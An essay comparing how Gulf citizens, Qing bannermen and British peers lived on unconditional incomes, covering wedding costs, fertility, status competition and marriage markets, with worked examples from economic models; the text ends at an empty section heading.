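Kuwaitis had 33,323 babies in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to The Times Kuwait's *CAS records show more Kuwaiti, fewer non-Kuwaiti births*. It puts Kuwaiti women's fertility rate at 80.6 in 2023, down from 83.9 in 2022, presumably meaning births per 1,000 women of childbearing age. The 2023 rate works out at roughly 2.8 children per woman if Kuwaiti women are spread evenly over the ages from 15 to 49. Gulf News reported that nearly half of Kuwaitis were unmarried, but its own numbers give 38 per cent and seem to include teenagers.

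In Qatar's 2020 census, 14.5 per cent of Qatari women aged 35 to 44 had never married, compared with 11.4 per cent of men, according to GLMM's *Qatar*. One reason for the difference may be that Qatari men now marry foreigners more often than Qatari women do. By Akhtar's figures, 5 per cent of the Qatari men who married in 1985 took a foreign wife, and 12 per cent of the women took a foreign husband. By 2018 the shares were 13 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women. That year 165 more Qatari men than women married foreigners, or about one for every twelve Qatari brides.

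### What a groom pays for

A Gulf groom usually has three large expenses: the bride payment (*mahr*), the wedding and a home. The *mahr* is a gift from the groom to the bride, and couples usually write the amount into the marriage contract. The money is hers, so it may stay within the new household, unlike money spent on a hall or a dress.

In Qatar, men and women celebrate weddings separately, and the groom generally pays for both celebrations. Hiring a banquet hall cost $19,000 to $42,000 around 2013, according to *Wed and in the red* in Maclean's. One man had saved for nine years for a $125,000 wedding and was already getting divorced.

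Sums in the UAE can be far larger. *Dawn of the Dh8m wedding*, an opinion column in The National, describes a bride who received 250,000 dirhams (about $68,000) and whose wedding cost 8 million (about $2.2 million). The columnist put even a modest wedding at 1 to 2 million dirhams. A plain designer dress cost 60,000, and lace and crystals could add 130,000. These are one writer's impressions, probably of a wealthy circle, and many Emiratis must spend much less. The column also mentions a man who regretted his engagement because the bride's family expected him to buy a new home as well as pay for the wedding.

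A couple who wanted a small wedding would have to persuade their families. *Understanding Changing Patterns of Marriage and Transitions into Parenthood among Qatari Youth* (Lari and Al-Thani, 2023) reports a Qatar University telephone survey of 1,989 Qataris aged 18 to 29. Among those who answered a question about how they chose their spouse, family or relatives had arranged the marriages of 82 per cent of the men and 91 per cent of the women. Tribe, social class and employment are among the main influences on the choice, and lineage can rule out a match. About nine in ten respondents, and 87 per cent of the women, agreed that a man is financially responsible for his family.

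Each family therefore has reasons to match or exceed what others have spent. Some people take the size of the bride payment as a measure of the bride's worth, so her parents may fear that a small one would lower the family's standing. Qatari couples invite many guests because leaving out an acquaintance could give offence. According to the column in The National, many families who are not rich go into debt to outdo their neighbours. Once one cousin has had a three-day wedding, a single evening that nobody would have minded before looks inadequate.

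For *Delayed Marriage and Shifting Attitudes Toward Marriage Among Emirati Youth in Dubai*, Al Mazrouei (2026) interviewed 17 younger and older people. Interviewees mainly attributed men's delay to the cost of marrying and of a separate home. Women's reasons also included education, a wish for financial stability before having children, and social pressure to live up to an ideal of marriage. Interviewees also described marriage as a lower priority than it used to be, and wanted to have smaller families and start them later. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is.

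In *The Causes of Delayed Marriage among Young Men* (Rehim, AL-Tkhayneh and Jabarah, 2023), 272 male students at Al Ain University gave a similar answer, naming high bride payments as one of the main causes. But both studies rely on what people say about marriage, and a man who would rather stay single may find it easier to say he can't afford a wedding.

### A model of spending for rank

Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, modelled this sort of competition in a society where people care about their rank in spending on one visible good. Everyone spends an inefficiently large amount on it, because each person is trying to overtake others who are doing the same. Greater equality of income can make this worse. When incomes are close together, spending slightly more moves a person ahead of many others, so it is more tempting.

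A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. Suppose that each of many grooms has an income z and spends x of it on a wedding. They all choose at the same time, everyone can see what each wedding cost, and the wedding has no value to the groom except for the rank it brings. His satisfaction is

U = (z − x)(1 + R),

where R is the share of grooms whose weddings cost less than his, from 0 to 1. The richer a groom is, the less he minds giving up a little money for a higher rank, so richer grooms hold more expensive weddings.

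In equilibrium, no groom can do better by changing only his own spending. A slightly more expensive wedding costs him dx, which matters to him in proportion to 1 + R. It raises his rank by dR, which matters in proportion to the money he has left. The loss and the gain must be equal:

(1 + R) dx = (z − x) dR.

This is the same as saying that x(1 + R) grows by z dR at each step up the ranking. The poorest groom has nobody to stay ahead of and spends nothing. Adding up the steps from him to any other groom gives

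x = M × R / (1 + R),

where M is the average income of all the grooms poorer than that one.

Two hypothetical towns each have an average income of $60,000. Incomes are spread evenly from $20,000 to $100,000 in the unequal town and range from $50,000 to $70,000 in the equal one.

| Groom's place in the ranking | Income, unequal town | Wedding, unequal town | Income, equal town | Wedding, equal town |
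|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| A quarter of the way up | $40,000 | $6,000 | $55,000 | $10,500 |
| Middle | $60,000 | $13,300 | $60,000 | $18,300 |
| Three-quarters of the way up | $80,000 | $21,400 | $65,000 | $24,600 |
| Richest | $100,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

The middle groom has the same income and rank in both towns, but spends $5,000 more in the equal one. The grooms below him there are richer, so he has to spend more to stay ahead of them. If every groom in either town halved his spending, the ranking would not change and everyone except the poorest would have more money left. No groom will do this alone, because he would fall behind.

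The result depends heavily on the assumption that people care only about rank. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) shows that if they care instead about how far they are behind or ahead of others, greater inequality can increase status spending by most people. In the rank model, a billionaire's wedding has no effect on poorer grooms, since M includes only people below them. If people care about the size of the gap, the wedding can raise spending at every level below. Hopkins cites two studies in which spending by the rich did affect other people's spending, which contradicts the pure rank model. The only study he knows of that tested the two assumptions against each other found that a mixture fitted best.

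Gulf weddings fit the general picture of costly competition in Hopkins and Kornienko's model, but they do not test its claim about equality. A test would compare wedding spending among groups of citizens with the same average income but different spreads of income. The closest evidence is a loose comparison between countries, which cannot separate the effect of equality from that of average income. Maclean's reports that weddings cost less in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia than in Qatar, although Gengler and colleagues found that citizens' household incomes vary less in those two countries. This is the opposite of what the claim about equality predicts, but Bahrainis and Saudis are also poorer on average, and the model predicts that people in a poorer society spend less on status.

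### Grants, group weddings and free halls

The UAE started its Marriage Fund in 1992 to encourage citizens to marry each other. In a 2012 survey by the fund, 87 per cent of respondents blamed the decline in marriages on cost. According to Maclean's, the fund paid citizens $3.3 million in one year around that time and held group weddings for 224 grooms.

Grants and group weddings should have different effects if grooms are competing for rank. Suppose the government gave $10,000 to every groom in the example above. The average income of the men below the middle groom would rise by $10,000, so the middle groom would spend about $3,300 of his grant on a bigger wedding to keep his rank. The richest groom would spend half of his. A group wedding gives every groom the same celebration, so families can't compete over the wedding itself, though they can still compete over the bride payment and the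 house.

This advantage depends on families accepting a shared or subsidised wedding as respectable. Al Mazrouei's interviewees approved in principle of the Marriage Fund and a newer programme, Dubai Weddings, but found the money insufficient, the publicity poor and cultural acceptance weak. A free hall may suggest that the groom could not afford one. For *Marriage, Housing, and Stability* (2026), Albahar interviewed 15 people from several emirates, including some who had received support and one policymaker. They appreciated the grants but considered housing more important to a family's long-term security.

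Dubai Weddings began in early 2024 and offers citizens public wedding venues, training, counselling and help with housing and money. Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai Weddings' initiative continues to expand footprint* reports that by August 2026 the programme had held 2,898 weddings and helped to form 1,411 families, with 418 babies born to them, and that 99.3 per cent of beneficiaries were satisfied. There are probably about two weddings per family because men and women celebrate separately. These figures don't show that the programme caused any marriages or births, since many of the couples would presumably have married anyway.

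The UAE has since widened its efforts. In July 2025 the minister of family was preparing a national fertility strategy, according to The National's *Reversing declining Emirati birth rate a major priority, says minister* (2025). The government declared 2026 the Year of the Family. It also adopted a plan to increase Emirati marriages and births by 2031, which is described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of National Family Growth Agenda 2031*. It is too early to see any effect on births.

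Births to Emiratis fell from 34,618 in 2014 to 29,926 in 2023, even though the Marriage Fund had been running for more than 20 years. They might have fallen further without it. Lotteries provide better evidence about how money affects marriage, because chance decides who receives the money.

### Why families are smaller

Later marriage leaves less time to have children, and it probably explains much of the early fall in Qatar's fertility rate. Women's average age at first marriage rose by almost five years between 1986 and 2010, while the fertility rate fell from about 5.8 to 3.6 children per woman. But the marriage age rose by only one more year between 2010 and 2021, while the fertility rate fell by another 1.1 children by 2020. Married couples must therefore be having fewer children or waiting longer between them, unless the number of women who never marry has grown very quickly. Divorce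 is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the Qatari divorce rate fell until 2018.

Most young Qataris say their ideal family is large. In the Qatar University survey, 53 per cent of respondents considered five to nine children ideal, and 16 per cent of men wanted ten or more. Only 45 per cent of women wanted fewer than five. Lari and Al-Thani write that modern families prefer two children, which is hard to reconcile with their own survey. Perhaps cost or lack of time prevents people from having the families they want. But naming an ideal commits no one to it, and some who named a large number may change their minds after the second baby.

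Researchers often attribute the decline to women's education and work. Many more Qatari women than men now go to university, and some delay marriage until they have a degree or a career. Fargues (2019), in *Empowering women and fostering fertility*, asks whether Qatar's support for women's education and employment conflicts with its policy of encouraging births. But *Fertility Transitions in Qatar*, a study of Qatari women, found that neither education nor employment had a significant effect on fertility at a given age. This weakens the claim that graduates have fewer children than less educated women. Educated women may still have changed what everyone expects of marriage, in which case women without degrees may be having fewer children too.

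City life is a less convincing explanation for the recent fall. Most Qataris already lived in or around Doha in the mid-1980s, when women were having almost six children each. Since then, Gulf House reports, homes shared by several generations have become rare, so parents have less help from relatives nearby and couples need a place of their own. This makes housing more important, as the interviews by Al Mazrouei and Albahar also suggest. But none of these studies compared couples who received a house early with similar couples who had to wait, so it is unclear how many births the wait prevents. A committee of the UAE's parliament added obesity, diabetes and inactivity to its list of twelve obstacles to higher birth rates, but did not show how much any of them matters.

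Fertility is falling almost everywhere, which complicates all these explanations. DW reports large falls over the past two to three decades in almost all Middle Eastern countries, including some with little oil. In Saudi Arabia, where the state supports each citizen less generously than in Qatar, fertility fell from nearly four children per woman to about two in twenty years, according to Gulf House. The cost of Gulf weddings may be delaying some marriages, but a cause peculiar to rich Gulf families cannot explain such a widespread decline.

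The state's money did not stop the decline, though it may have slowed it. Qatari and Emirati women still have more children than women in most rich countries, and more than the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself. This may be because the state pays for schools, healthcare and much of the housing, or because the Gulf's fertility was still very high in the 1980s and has had less time to fall.

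## Qing bannermen: a hereditary class on state stipends

China's bannermen lived on state stipends for far longer than Gulf citizens have lived on oil revenue. They belonged to the Eight Banners, the military organisation with which the Manchus conquered China in 1644 and founded the Qing dynasty. Their descendants inherited membership, and the state supported them with silver, grain and housing until the dynasty fell in 1912, and in Beijing for some years afterwards. In return, it expected them to serve as soldiers or officials. They could also farm, but the state barred them from trade and other occupations.

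### Stipends and posts

A banner included soldiers and their wives, children and unemployed relatives. According to Rhoads (2000), in *Manchus and Han*, the state registered these families separately from commoners, punished their crimes more lightly and forbade them to marry outside the banners. About half of them were assigned to Beijing, and most of the others to garrisons across the empire. A bannerman who went more than about 13 miles from the capital without permission counted as a deserter.

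A bannerman needed a post to receive a stipend, and the state called a man without a post *xiansan*, or idle. The table combines Rhoads's figures for the emperor's escort with figures from Zheng (2025), *Parties and Scandals*. A tael was a little over an ounce of silver, and a picul of grain was roughly 100 litres.

| Recipient | Silver per year (taels) | Grain per year (piculs) |
|---|---|---|
| Prince of the first degree | 10,000 | 5,000 |
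| Duke of the first degree, outside the imperial clan | 700 | 350 |
| Lowest titled noble of the imperial clan | 110 | 55 |
| Soldier of the emperor's escort | 48 | 22 |
| Cavalryman in Beijing | 36 | 23 |
| Foot soldier in Beijing | 18 | 11 |
| Idle bannerman | 1–2, from casual work | None |

Even a common banner soldier earned at least twice as much as his counterpart in the main Han Chinese army. Around 1800 he was also unlikely to do much fighting, according to Porter's *Zhao Quan Adds a Salary*. A post therefore gave its holder a nearly unconditional livelihood, much like an undemanding government job in Kuwait.

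Zhao Quan, a commoner in Guangzhou whose father had lost his place in the banners, tried to get his family back on the payroll. In 1793 he gave his newborn son to a Manchu relative by marriage, who registered the boy as his own. The two men planned to share the boy's future salary. When the son became a cavalryman 20 years later, the adoptive father refused to share, and Zhao told the young man the truth. Fearing punishment, the son confessed to his commander and lost both his post and his banner status. The adoptive father received 100 lashes, and Zhao died in custody.

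The number of posts hardly changed while the banner population grew. Rhoads estimates that by the late nineteenth century there were some 300,000 soldiers among six million banner people, or about one post for every ten men. But that ratio comes from family genealogies and village registers in Manchuria, where many banner people farmed. In three companies from the Beijing area in 1904, between 47 and 62 per cent of adult men had posts. Posts were probably much scarcer in Manchuria than in the capital, and six million may be too high an estimate of the total banner population.

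The pay for a post also bought less over time, because the scale stayed the same while prices rose. After the Taiping Rebellion (1851–64) the court cut stipends by 30 to 40 per cent and replaced its grants for weddings and funerals with loans. The novelist Lao She, whose father earned three taels a month as a palace guard, recalled that the family spent each payment on old debts and then had to borrow again. An edict of 1865 allowed banner people to leave and earn their own living, but officials never put it into effect.

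### Rank inside the banners

Bannermen ranked one another partly by descent, as Gulf citizens do. Manchu banners stood above Mongol ones, and both stood above the Han-martial banners, whose members descended from Han Chinese who had joined the Manchus or been captured by them. Hereditary servants came last. Banners were also ranked by colour, from Bordered Yellow down to Bordered Blue, and families who had joined before 1644 outranked later arrivals. Place of service mattered too. According to Chen's *State-Sponsored Inequality*, bannermen in Beijing received the most material support and had the best chances of promotion, while those in Manchuria received the least support.

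High rank could be hard to pass on in the imperial clan. The eldest son of a third-rank prince usually inherited the fourth rank, while his younger brothers dropped to the ninth. By the end of the dynasty, very few of the imperial lineage's about 49,000 members held titles. Closeness to the throne could reverse the decline. Yikuang, a great-grandson of an emperor, held only the tenth rank when he inherited the family estate in 1850. He had a long association with the Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the late Qing court, and became a prince of the first rank and then China's first prime minister.

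Government office was another source of rank, and bannermen had a large advantage in getting it. They made up at most a few per cent of the population but supplied 57 per cent of the dynasty's governors-general. The state reserved 68 per cent of posts in the main central agencies for them. They could also qualify through an easier examination in translation, but it had little prestige, and the ablest candidates preferred the ordinary one. Achievement therefore still counted among people who owed their opportunities to birth. The Wanggiya clan hired eminent Chinese scholars as tutors, built its children a large library and produced high officials in nearly every generation.

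Leading families also displayed their military origins at home. Qiu, in *Power and Identity in the Qing Empire*, studied lists of goods the state had confiscated from 77 Manchu and 17 Mongol banner families. These families decorated their houses with martial objects and with carvings that recalled their ancestors' way of life or the emperor's power, whereas Han elites preferred antiquities. Qiu concludes that bannermen kept a separate identity as military men. But emperors pressed them to practise archery, so displaying a bow may have shown obedience as much as pride.

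### The man with the bird cage

Bannermen are popularly remembered as idlers with refined tastes. In a 1935 novel by Li Jieren, set in the last years of the Qing, the men of Chengdu's Manchu quarter stroll about with bird cages and fishing rods, and the women smoke long bamboo pipes. Revolutionaries had already spread a harsher version. One of them, Chen Tianhua, wrote in 1903 that the Manchus had never farmed or laboured and simply lived off the Han. This was untrue of Manchuria. In the banner village of Daoyi in the late eighteenth century, 4 per cent of the men were soldiers, 3 per cent were hereditary craftsmen, and most of the rest farmed.

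Some foreign visitors agreed with the revolutionaries. Alexander Hosie, a British consular official who saw the Chengdu garrison in the early 1880s, described its people as badly dressed, "lazy-looking" parasites. But the government had cut their pay and still barred them from trade, so a passing visitor could not tell whether they were lazy or had no work they were allowed to do.

Earlier evidence comes from the emperors, who complained for generations about how bannermen spent their time. In 1808 the Jiaqing emperor told them to practise riding, archery and the Manchu language and to give up drink, gambling, prostitutes and extravagance. The court had also banned them from performing songs and scenes from plays, which suggests that some of them did. These complaints show that the pastimes existed, but not how common they were. The emperors were also comparing bannermen with an ideal of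 the Manchu warrior that few could have lived up to in peacetime.

Zheng's study of an 1838 scandal suggests that only a small elite enjoyed the most extravagant pleasures. The abbess of a convent outside Beijing threw herself a birthday party for several dozen guests, including a prince, two dukes and several government officials. They smoked opium, sang with prostitutes and stayed until dawn. The emperor feared that such conduct was spreading through the banners, but ordinary soldiers could not have afforded it. Bannermen later retold the affair in an anecdotal memoir and in two *zidishu*, a kind of popular ballad associated with the banners, and Zheng finds that these accounts treat the revellers with contempt. The ballads are also evidence that bannermen used their free time more creatively than the stereotype allows.

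### Land instead of stipends at Shuangcheng

In the early nineteenth century the government tried to support some bannermen with land instead of silver. It had tried this before at Lalin in Manchuria, where it settled 3,000 households from Beijing between 1742 and 1758, but many of these city families could not adapt to farming and went home. This time it began with people who knew the region, moving 3,000 banner households from elsewhere in Manchuria to nearby Shuangcheng between 1815 and 1820. Another 698 households, mostly from Beijing, followed over the next two decades. The first 53 of these arrived in 1824 after a wagon journey of about six weeks.

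Chen calls the two groups rural and metropolitan bannermen. Households within each group received equal amounts of land, but metropolitan households got twice as much as rural ones because the government wanted to preserve the Beijing families' elite status. Other bannermen and commoners moved in without permission and got no land. The state had thus deliberately given neighbours different ranks and amounts of wealth, and it kept detailed records of what followed. Chen uses registers covering 107,890 people between 1866 and 1913, along with records of landholding up to 1906.

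The metropolitan bannermen knew little about farming and there was more land than people to work it, so many newcomers without land became tenants or labourers. These tenants earned more from each unit of land than their landlords did, and some became affluent. But registered land brought political rights and standing that a tenant's income did not. Some unofficial settlers cleared new fields for themselves but lost them to metropolitan and rural bannermen, who could call on the state to back their claims.

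Individual families rose and fell a good deal, as some cleared or bought extra land and others lost their allotments. Local officials tolerated forbidden sales as long as the parties reported them as official transfers. Most members of the two privileged groups still kept their position. Chen describes the result as "stratification without concentration", meaning that a stable class of bannermen held the land, but it did not become concentrated among a few of them.

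People in wealthier households were also more likely to marry and tended to have more surviving children. Wealth probably both resulted from and contributed to family size, because land made it easier to support a family and extra workers helped the family keep its land. A household without a male heir would die out, but having several sons could also cause trouble if the family followed the usual Chinese custom of dividing property equally among them. Banner rules passed registered land to a single heir, and families chose whichever system suited them.

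In 1906 the government let bannermen and commoners trade land freely, which ended the legal basis of the hierarchy. By then the groups had developed separate identities, which continued to shape local disputes after the revolution of 1911. Rhoads reports that banner people still owned 83 per cent of Shuangcheng's farmland well after the dynasty fell. The distinction between metropolitan and rural bannermen, which officials had created less than a century earlier, also survived the dynasty's fall.

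### Births in the imperial lineage

Members of the imperial lineage came closer to an unconditional livelihood than other banner people, since even men without a title or a post received a guaranteed payment. The demographers James Lee, Wang Feng and Cameron Campbell have used the lineage's unusually detailed genealogy, together with other records, to argue that Chinese couples deliberately limited their families. They maintain that wives in China had children more slowly than wives in Europe, because couples had their first child later after marrying, left longer gaps between births and stopped earlier.

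*Infant and Child Mortality among the Qing Nobility* (Lee, Wang and Campbell 1994) examined the deaths of infants, children and young adults among 33,000 lineage members born in Beijing between 1700 and 1840. It concluded that many couples in the late eighteenth century regularly used infanticide to control the number and sex of their children. If so, a guaranteed income did not lead these families to raise every child they could. Men could also take concubines, so a rich man might have many children even if no woman in his household did.

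Wolf and Engelen reject the argument for deliberate control. They say the evidence for widespread birth control is lacking, total fertility was much higher in China than in Europe, and Chinese couples had as many children as their circumstances allowed. The two sides' claims about birth rates can both be true, because Chinese women married younger and almost all married. Suppose Chinese wives had a child every four years over 25 years of marriage, and European wives had one every two and a half years over 15 years. The Chinese wives would have 6.25 children each and the European wives 6. If one European woman in six never married, the average for all European women would be 5.

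Long breastfeeding, poor health and husbands' absences can widen the gaps between births, so wide gaps do not prove a deliberate choice. Infanticide is deliberate, but it limits the number of surviving children without reducing births. The 1994 study also had to infer it from patterns in the recorded deaths.

The likeliest explanation for the lineage's behaviour is something it shared with many other families in China, such as customs about breastfeeding or the timing of births. The same demographers reported low fertility within marriage among banner farmers in the north-east, who had no titles and mostly no stipends. Falling stipends are a weaker explanation, because the large cuts came after the Taiping Rebellion, decades too late to account for infanticide in the eighteenth century, although rising prices may have strained family finances earlier. Social rank may have motivated titled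 fathers, whose younger sons would fall several ranks, but very few men had titles to pass on. Money still made some difference to family size, judging by the better-off households in Shuangcheng.

### When the payments stopped

When the last emperor abdicated in February 1912, the new republic promised to continue the stipends until it had found bannermen another living, which it never did. Rhoads reports that in Beijing the grain payments stopped around 1913–14 and the silver payments shrank after 1916. By the early 1920s bannermen received only a little copper money at three festivals a year, and those payments ended in late 1924. In the provinces, payments stopped at once in cities where the garrison had fought the revolution to the end, and usually within months elsewhere. Some homeless banner people starved or froze to death in the first winter.

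The authorities in Jingzhou, a garrison city with 20,000 banner people, tried sending the poorest to other towns with $30 each and orders never to come back. As many as half had left by the end of 1912. But nobody had taught them a trade, and most soon headed home.

In the 1920s about three-quarters of Beijing's 10,000 policemen had banner status, and Manchus dominated rickshaw pulling, which was exhausting and badly paid. Sidney Gamble, who surveyed Beijing in the late 1910s, wrote that many Manchus would rather starve than work, but this evidence makes his claim doubtful as a general description. Lack of training was probably a greater obstacle than dislike of work, since the Qing had barred Manchus from most occupations for more than 250 years. Many Han employers also refused to hire anyone they thought was Manchu.

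Banner status had become something to hide. Thousands of families had once depended on being listed in the banner registers, but people now petitioned the government to reclassify them as civilians and give them Chinese surnames. One Beijing doctor obtained a medical licence only after doing so. When sociologists surveyed a banner village near Beijing in 1928, fewer than 3 per cent of its 2,437 inhabitants admitted to being Manchu. Some Manchu women now married Han men, partly because Manchu men were often too poor to attract a wife.

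Banner people in rural Manchuria fared better. They had always depended less on stipends, and could farm, hunt and fish when the money stopped. They also had the advantages of living in a region with many other banner people and having seen less of the revolution's violence. But unlike soldiers' families in Beijing, Shuangcheng's bannermen had land that gave them an income independent of government payments.

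## The British peerage and its marriage market

Like the bannermen of Shuangcheng, British peers inherited land that supported them whether or not they worked. A peer held one of five hereditary titles (in descending rank, duke, marquess, earl, viscount or baron) and usually had a seat in the House of Lords. In 1873 peers made up about half of the 363 people who owned at least 10,000 acres in England (Taylor, *The Downton Abbey Effect*, 2021). Tenant farmers worked the land and paid rent. John Bateman's 1883 directory of great landowners set its main threshold at 3,000 acres worth £3,000 a year, or £1 an acre. At that rate, 10,000 acres would bring in £10,000 a year, when a farm labourer might earn £40.

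Very few people had this livelihood. Only the holder of a title was legally a peer, according to *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*. A duke's younger sons were legally commoners, and so was his heir until the duke died, although people addressed them all as lords. The eldest son normally inherited the estate as well as the title, while his brothers received an allowance or a lump sum and his sisters a dowry. Most children of these families therefore grew up with an unconditional livelihood that they would not inherit.

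### What ranked a landed family

An earl ranked above a viscount, and an earl with an older title ranked above one with a newer title. Status also depended on land, government office and a place at court. Taylor argues that a family with money from trade usually had to buy an estate, live on its rents and learn the right manners before aristocrats would accept its children or grandchildren as spouses. Only nine of the new peers created between 1832 and 1883 had no land. Manners were harder to acquire than land, because people learned them in childhood. Fox hunting and shooting required both land and leisure, and a host's guest list showed whom he considered his equals.

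Some economists think such customs exist mainly to limit entry. *Social status and economic performance* (1998), a survey of the research, describes how a privileged group can require its members to do something costly, such as spending conspicuously or avoiding paid work, and shun those who refuse. Veblen treated idleness as evidence of wealth, and on this view it is also a condition of belonging to the group.

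The sociologist Norbert Elias described an extreme case, the French royal court, in *The Court Society* (1969). At Versailles, rank determined who could enter the king's bedroom as he got up and who could hand him his shirt. These privileges had no practical use, but a noble who gave one up fell behind those who kept theirs. One winter morning Marie Antoinette stood undressed and shivering while her chemise passed from hand to hand, because ladies of ever higher rank kept arriving and each had the right to give it to her. Nobles also had to spend as their rank required. The Duke of Richelieu once threw a purse of money out of the window because his son had brought it back unspent.

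Elias thought the king used this competition to control the nobility, though the historian Jeroen Duindam has argued that Elias exaggerated the king's control. Either way, nobles with secure titles still competed intensely. British peers spent less time at court, and they could also be important on their estates and in Parliament.

### Unpaid work and gambling

Men with a landed income could take work that brought rank but little or no pay. Members of the House of Commons received no salary until 1911, so many were men of independent means, including peers' sons. Until 1871 most army officers bought their commissions. Landowners often chose the parish clergyman and could appoint a relative. Most younger sons went into the army or the church, according to Taylor. They needed an occupation more than their eldest brother did, and the army and the church, unlike trade, did not lower their rank.

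A few peers did important science. In the 1840s the third Earl of Rosse built a telescope on his Irish estate that remained the world's largest for about 70 years, and he used it to discover that some nebulae are spiral. The third Baron Rayleigh won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904. Other aristocrats gambled, including Charles James Fox, a baron's younger son who became a leading politician. He had run up debts of more than £100,000 by the age of 25, and his father paid them. Famous men like these are poor evidence about the typical peer, who may have spent much of the week hunting, visiting neighbours and talking to his steward.

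### The London Season

Every year landed families went to London for the Season, several months of balls and parties at which their sons and daughters could meet. Hosts invited only families of the highest status, and taking part was very expensive, according to Axios' *What happened when the rich stopped intermarrying* (2022). A young man could meet many women there in a few weeks, nearly all of them suitable.

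Queen Victoria's mother died in March 1861 and her husband, Prince Albert, in December. The queen went into mourning, and the Season almost stopped from 1861 to 1863. Goñi (2022), in *Assortative Matching at the Top of the Distribution*, used the interruption to measure how much the Season had contributed to marriage within the elite.

Goñi compared women by their age at the time of the interruption. Comparing them by when they married could mislead, because some families may have chosen to wait until the parties resumed. Peers' daughters usually married in their early twenties. A girl of 15 in 1861 could wait for the next Season, and most women of 33 had either married already or never would. Goñi used the marriages of women born between 1815 and 1830 to calculate how likely a woman of each age would normally have been to marry during a three-year period like the interruption. Women don't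 choose their year of birth, so those with a high chance and those with a low chance should have been alike apart from age. Goñi then tested whether women with a higher chance married different kinds of men.

The main sample contained 644 peers' daughters who were aged 15 to 35 in 1861 and married at some point. Bateman's directory gave the landholdings of both spouses' families for 324 of them. Goñi found that the interruption increased marriages between peers' families and commoners by 40 per cent. It reduced sorting by land, the tendency of families with similar estates to intermarry, by 30 per cent.

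Axios reports that the brides married husbands whose families ranked 44 percentile points lower in landholding, and that the brides' brothers became 50 per cent less likely to enter parliament. Constituencies that the local peer's family no longer represented were then much less likely to oppose state education.

About 65 per cent of the 644 women married commoners, but a commoner was not necessarily poor. Among the 324 women whose husbands' families owned at least 2,000 acres, enough to appear in Bateman's directory, 47 per cent married commoners. The peerage had never been closed to outsiders, but the Season helped families choose which outsiders they met.

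Kattan, Mark and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on Assortative Matching at the Top of the Distribution*, reran the study with Goñi's data and code and found no coding errors. When they set the date of the interruption 10 to 20 years too late, the effect on marrying a commoner disappeared, as it should if the interruption caused it. The effect became slightly larger when they kept only the women with land data for both families.

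Some of the other results weakened when Kattan and colleagues compared women from the same county. Goñi had instead adjusted for the distance between a woman's family seat and London. Comparing within counties also accounts for things like the number of peerage families nearby. The effect on marrying a commoner stayed about the same size but became less certain (p = 0.08). Spouses' families still differed more in landholding, but there was no longer statistically significant evidence that the husband's family was the poorer one or that women became less likely to marry an heir.

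Age also complicates Goñi's explanation. Most groups of women older than 26 in 1861 were significantly more likely to marry commoners than the 16-year-olds were, although their chance of marrying during the interruption was similar or lower. Something other than the missing parties must have affected whom they married. Kattan and colleagues estimate a much larger effect for younger women, as Goñi's explanation predicts, but when they split the sample into two age groups, neither group's estimate was clearly different from zero. They conclude that the main findings are robust, which seems fair for marriages to commoners but too generous for marriages to heirs.

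If the main finding is right, these families relied partly on organised parties to stay exclusive, since three years with few parties were enough to change who married into them, even though their titles, land and preferences stayed the same.

### Marriage by wealth or by inherited rank

Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1991), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, modelled two ways a society might decide who marries whom. People in the model care about what they consume, whom they marry and how their sons' families fare, but don't value status for its own sake. Each man inherits capital from his parents, and he and his wife divide their income between their own consumption and a bequest to their son. Women differ in a quality that every man values and nobody can buy.

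In one equilibrium, women accept the richest man who proposes, so parents save more to improve their sons' chances. Because every family does this, the ranking of families by wealth stays the same. Every family except the poorest consumes less than it would if wealth had no effect on marriage, without getting a better match. Families compete harder when their fortunes are closer together, much as in Hopkins and Kornienko's model of status spending.

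In the other equilibrium, which Cole and colleagues call aristocratic, a man inherits his father's rank and marries a woman of matching rank. A larger bequest would not get his son a better match, so parents save only for other reasons. A man who marries out of rank loses the family's rank for all his descendants.

In a simple example, two families, the Norths and the Souths, can each leave their son £40,000 or £60,000. Before counting the son's marriage, a family gets 100 points of satisfaction from leaving £40,000 and 90 from leaving £60,000, because the parents then have less to spend on themselves. Both sons want to marry the same woman, and the family whose son marries her gains 30 points. If wealth decides which son she marries and the two are equally rich, each has an even chance, worth 15 points to his family.

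| What decides the match | Bequests | Norths | Souths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Both leave £40,000 | 115 | 115 |
| Wealth | Only the Norths leave £60,000 | 120 | 100 |
| Wealth | Both leave £60,000 | 105 | 105 |
| Inherited rank (Norths higher) | Both leave £40,000 | 130 | 100 |

When wealth decides the match, each family does better by leaving £60,000, whatever the other does, so both end up with 105 points when they could have had 115. When inherited rank decides it, this waste ends, but the Souths get only 100 points and cannot improve their son's match by saving.

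The Souths might try to break the rule by making their son so rich that the woman prefers him. Her male descendants would then lose a match worth 30 points in every later generation. If she values each generation's satisfaction at a fraction β of the previous generation's, her loss is

30β + 30β² + 30β³ + … = 30β / (1 − β).

This comes to 30 points if β is 0.5 and 120 points if it is 0.8. Suppose the Souths' money could give her and her descendants extra comfort worth at most 100 points. She would accept their son if β were 0.5 and refuse him if it were 0.8.

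Inherited rank survives only if people care enough about distant descendants. Cole and colleagues' proof also requires that extra consumption eventually adds very little satisfaction, which limits how far money can make up for lost rank. Wealth must also be spread out among the lowest families, because they have almost no rank to lose and the rule fails if any of them is rich enough to tempt a woman of higher rank. The penalty for breaking the rule can be milder than a total loss of rank if people care enough about the future. But a family that saved unusually hard for several generations might become rich enough to ignore the rule.

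A third, mixed equilibrium looks more like nineteenth-century Britain. Marriages depend on birth in an upper group and on wealth among everyone else. Families in the lower group save so much that any who start with some wealth eventually become richer than the aristocrats. The aristocrats still refuse to marry them, because they value their own rank more than anything this money could buy.

Marriages can also sort strongly by wealth in societies without a titled class. Niemesh and Ward (2026), in *For Richer or Poorer?*, compared the wealth of husbands' and wives' fathers in more than 1.5 million American marriages from 1850 to 1910. The link between the two fathers' wealth ranks was much stronger above the 90th percentile. A pure example of the aristocratic equilibrium is harder to find. Elias's nobles inherited their ranks, but they competed through etiquette and spending, which the model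 does not include.

### Heiresses and falling rents

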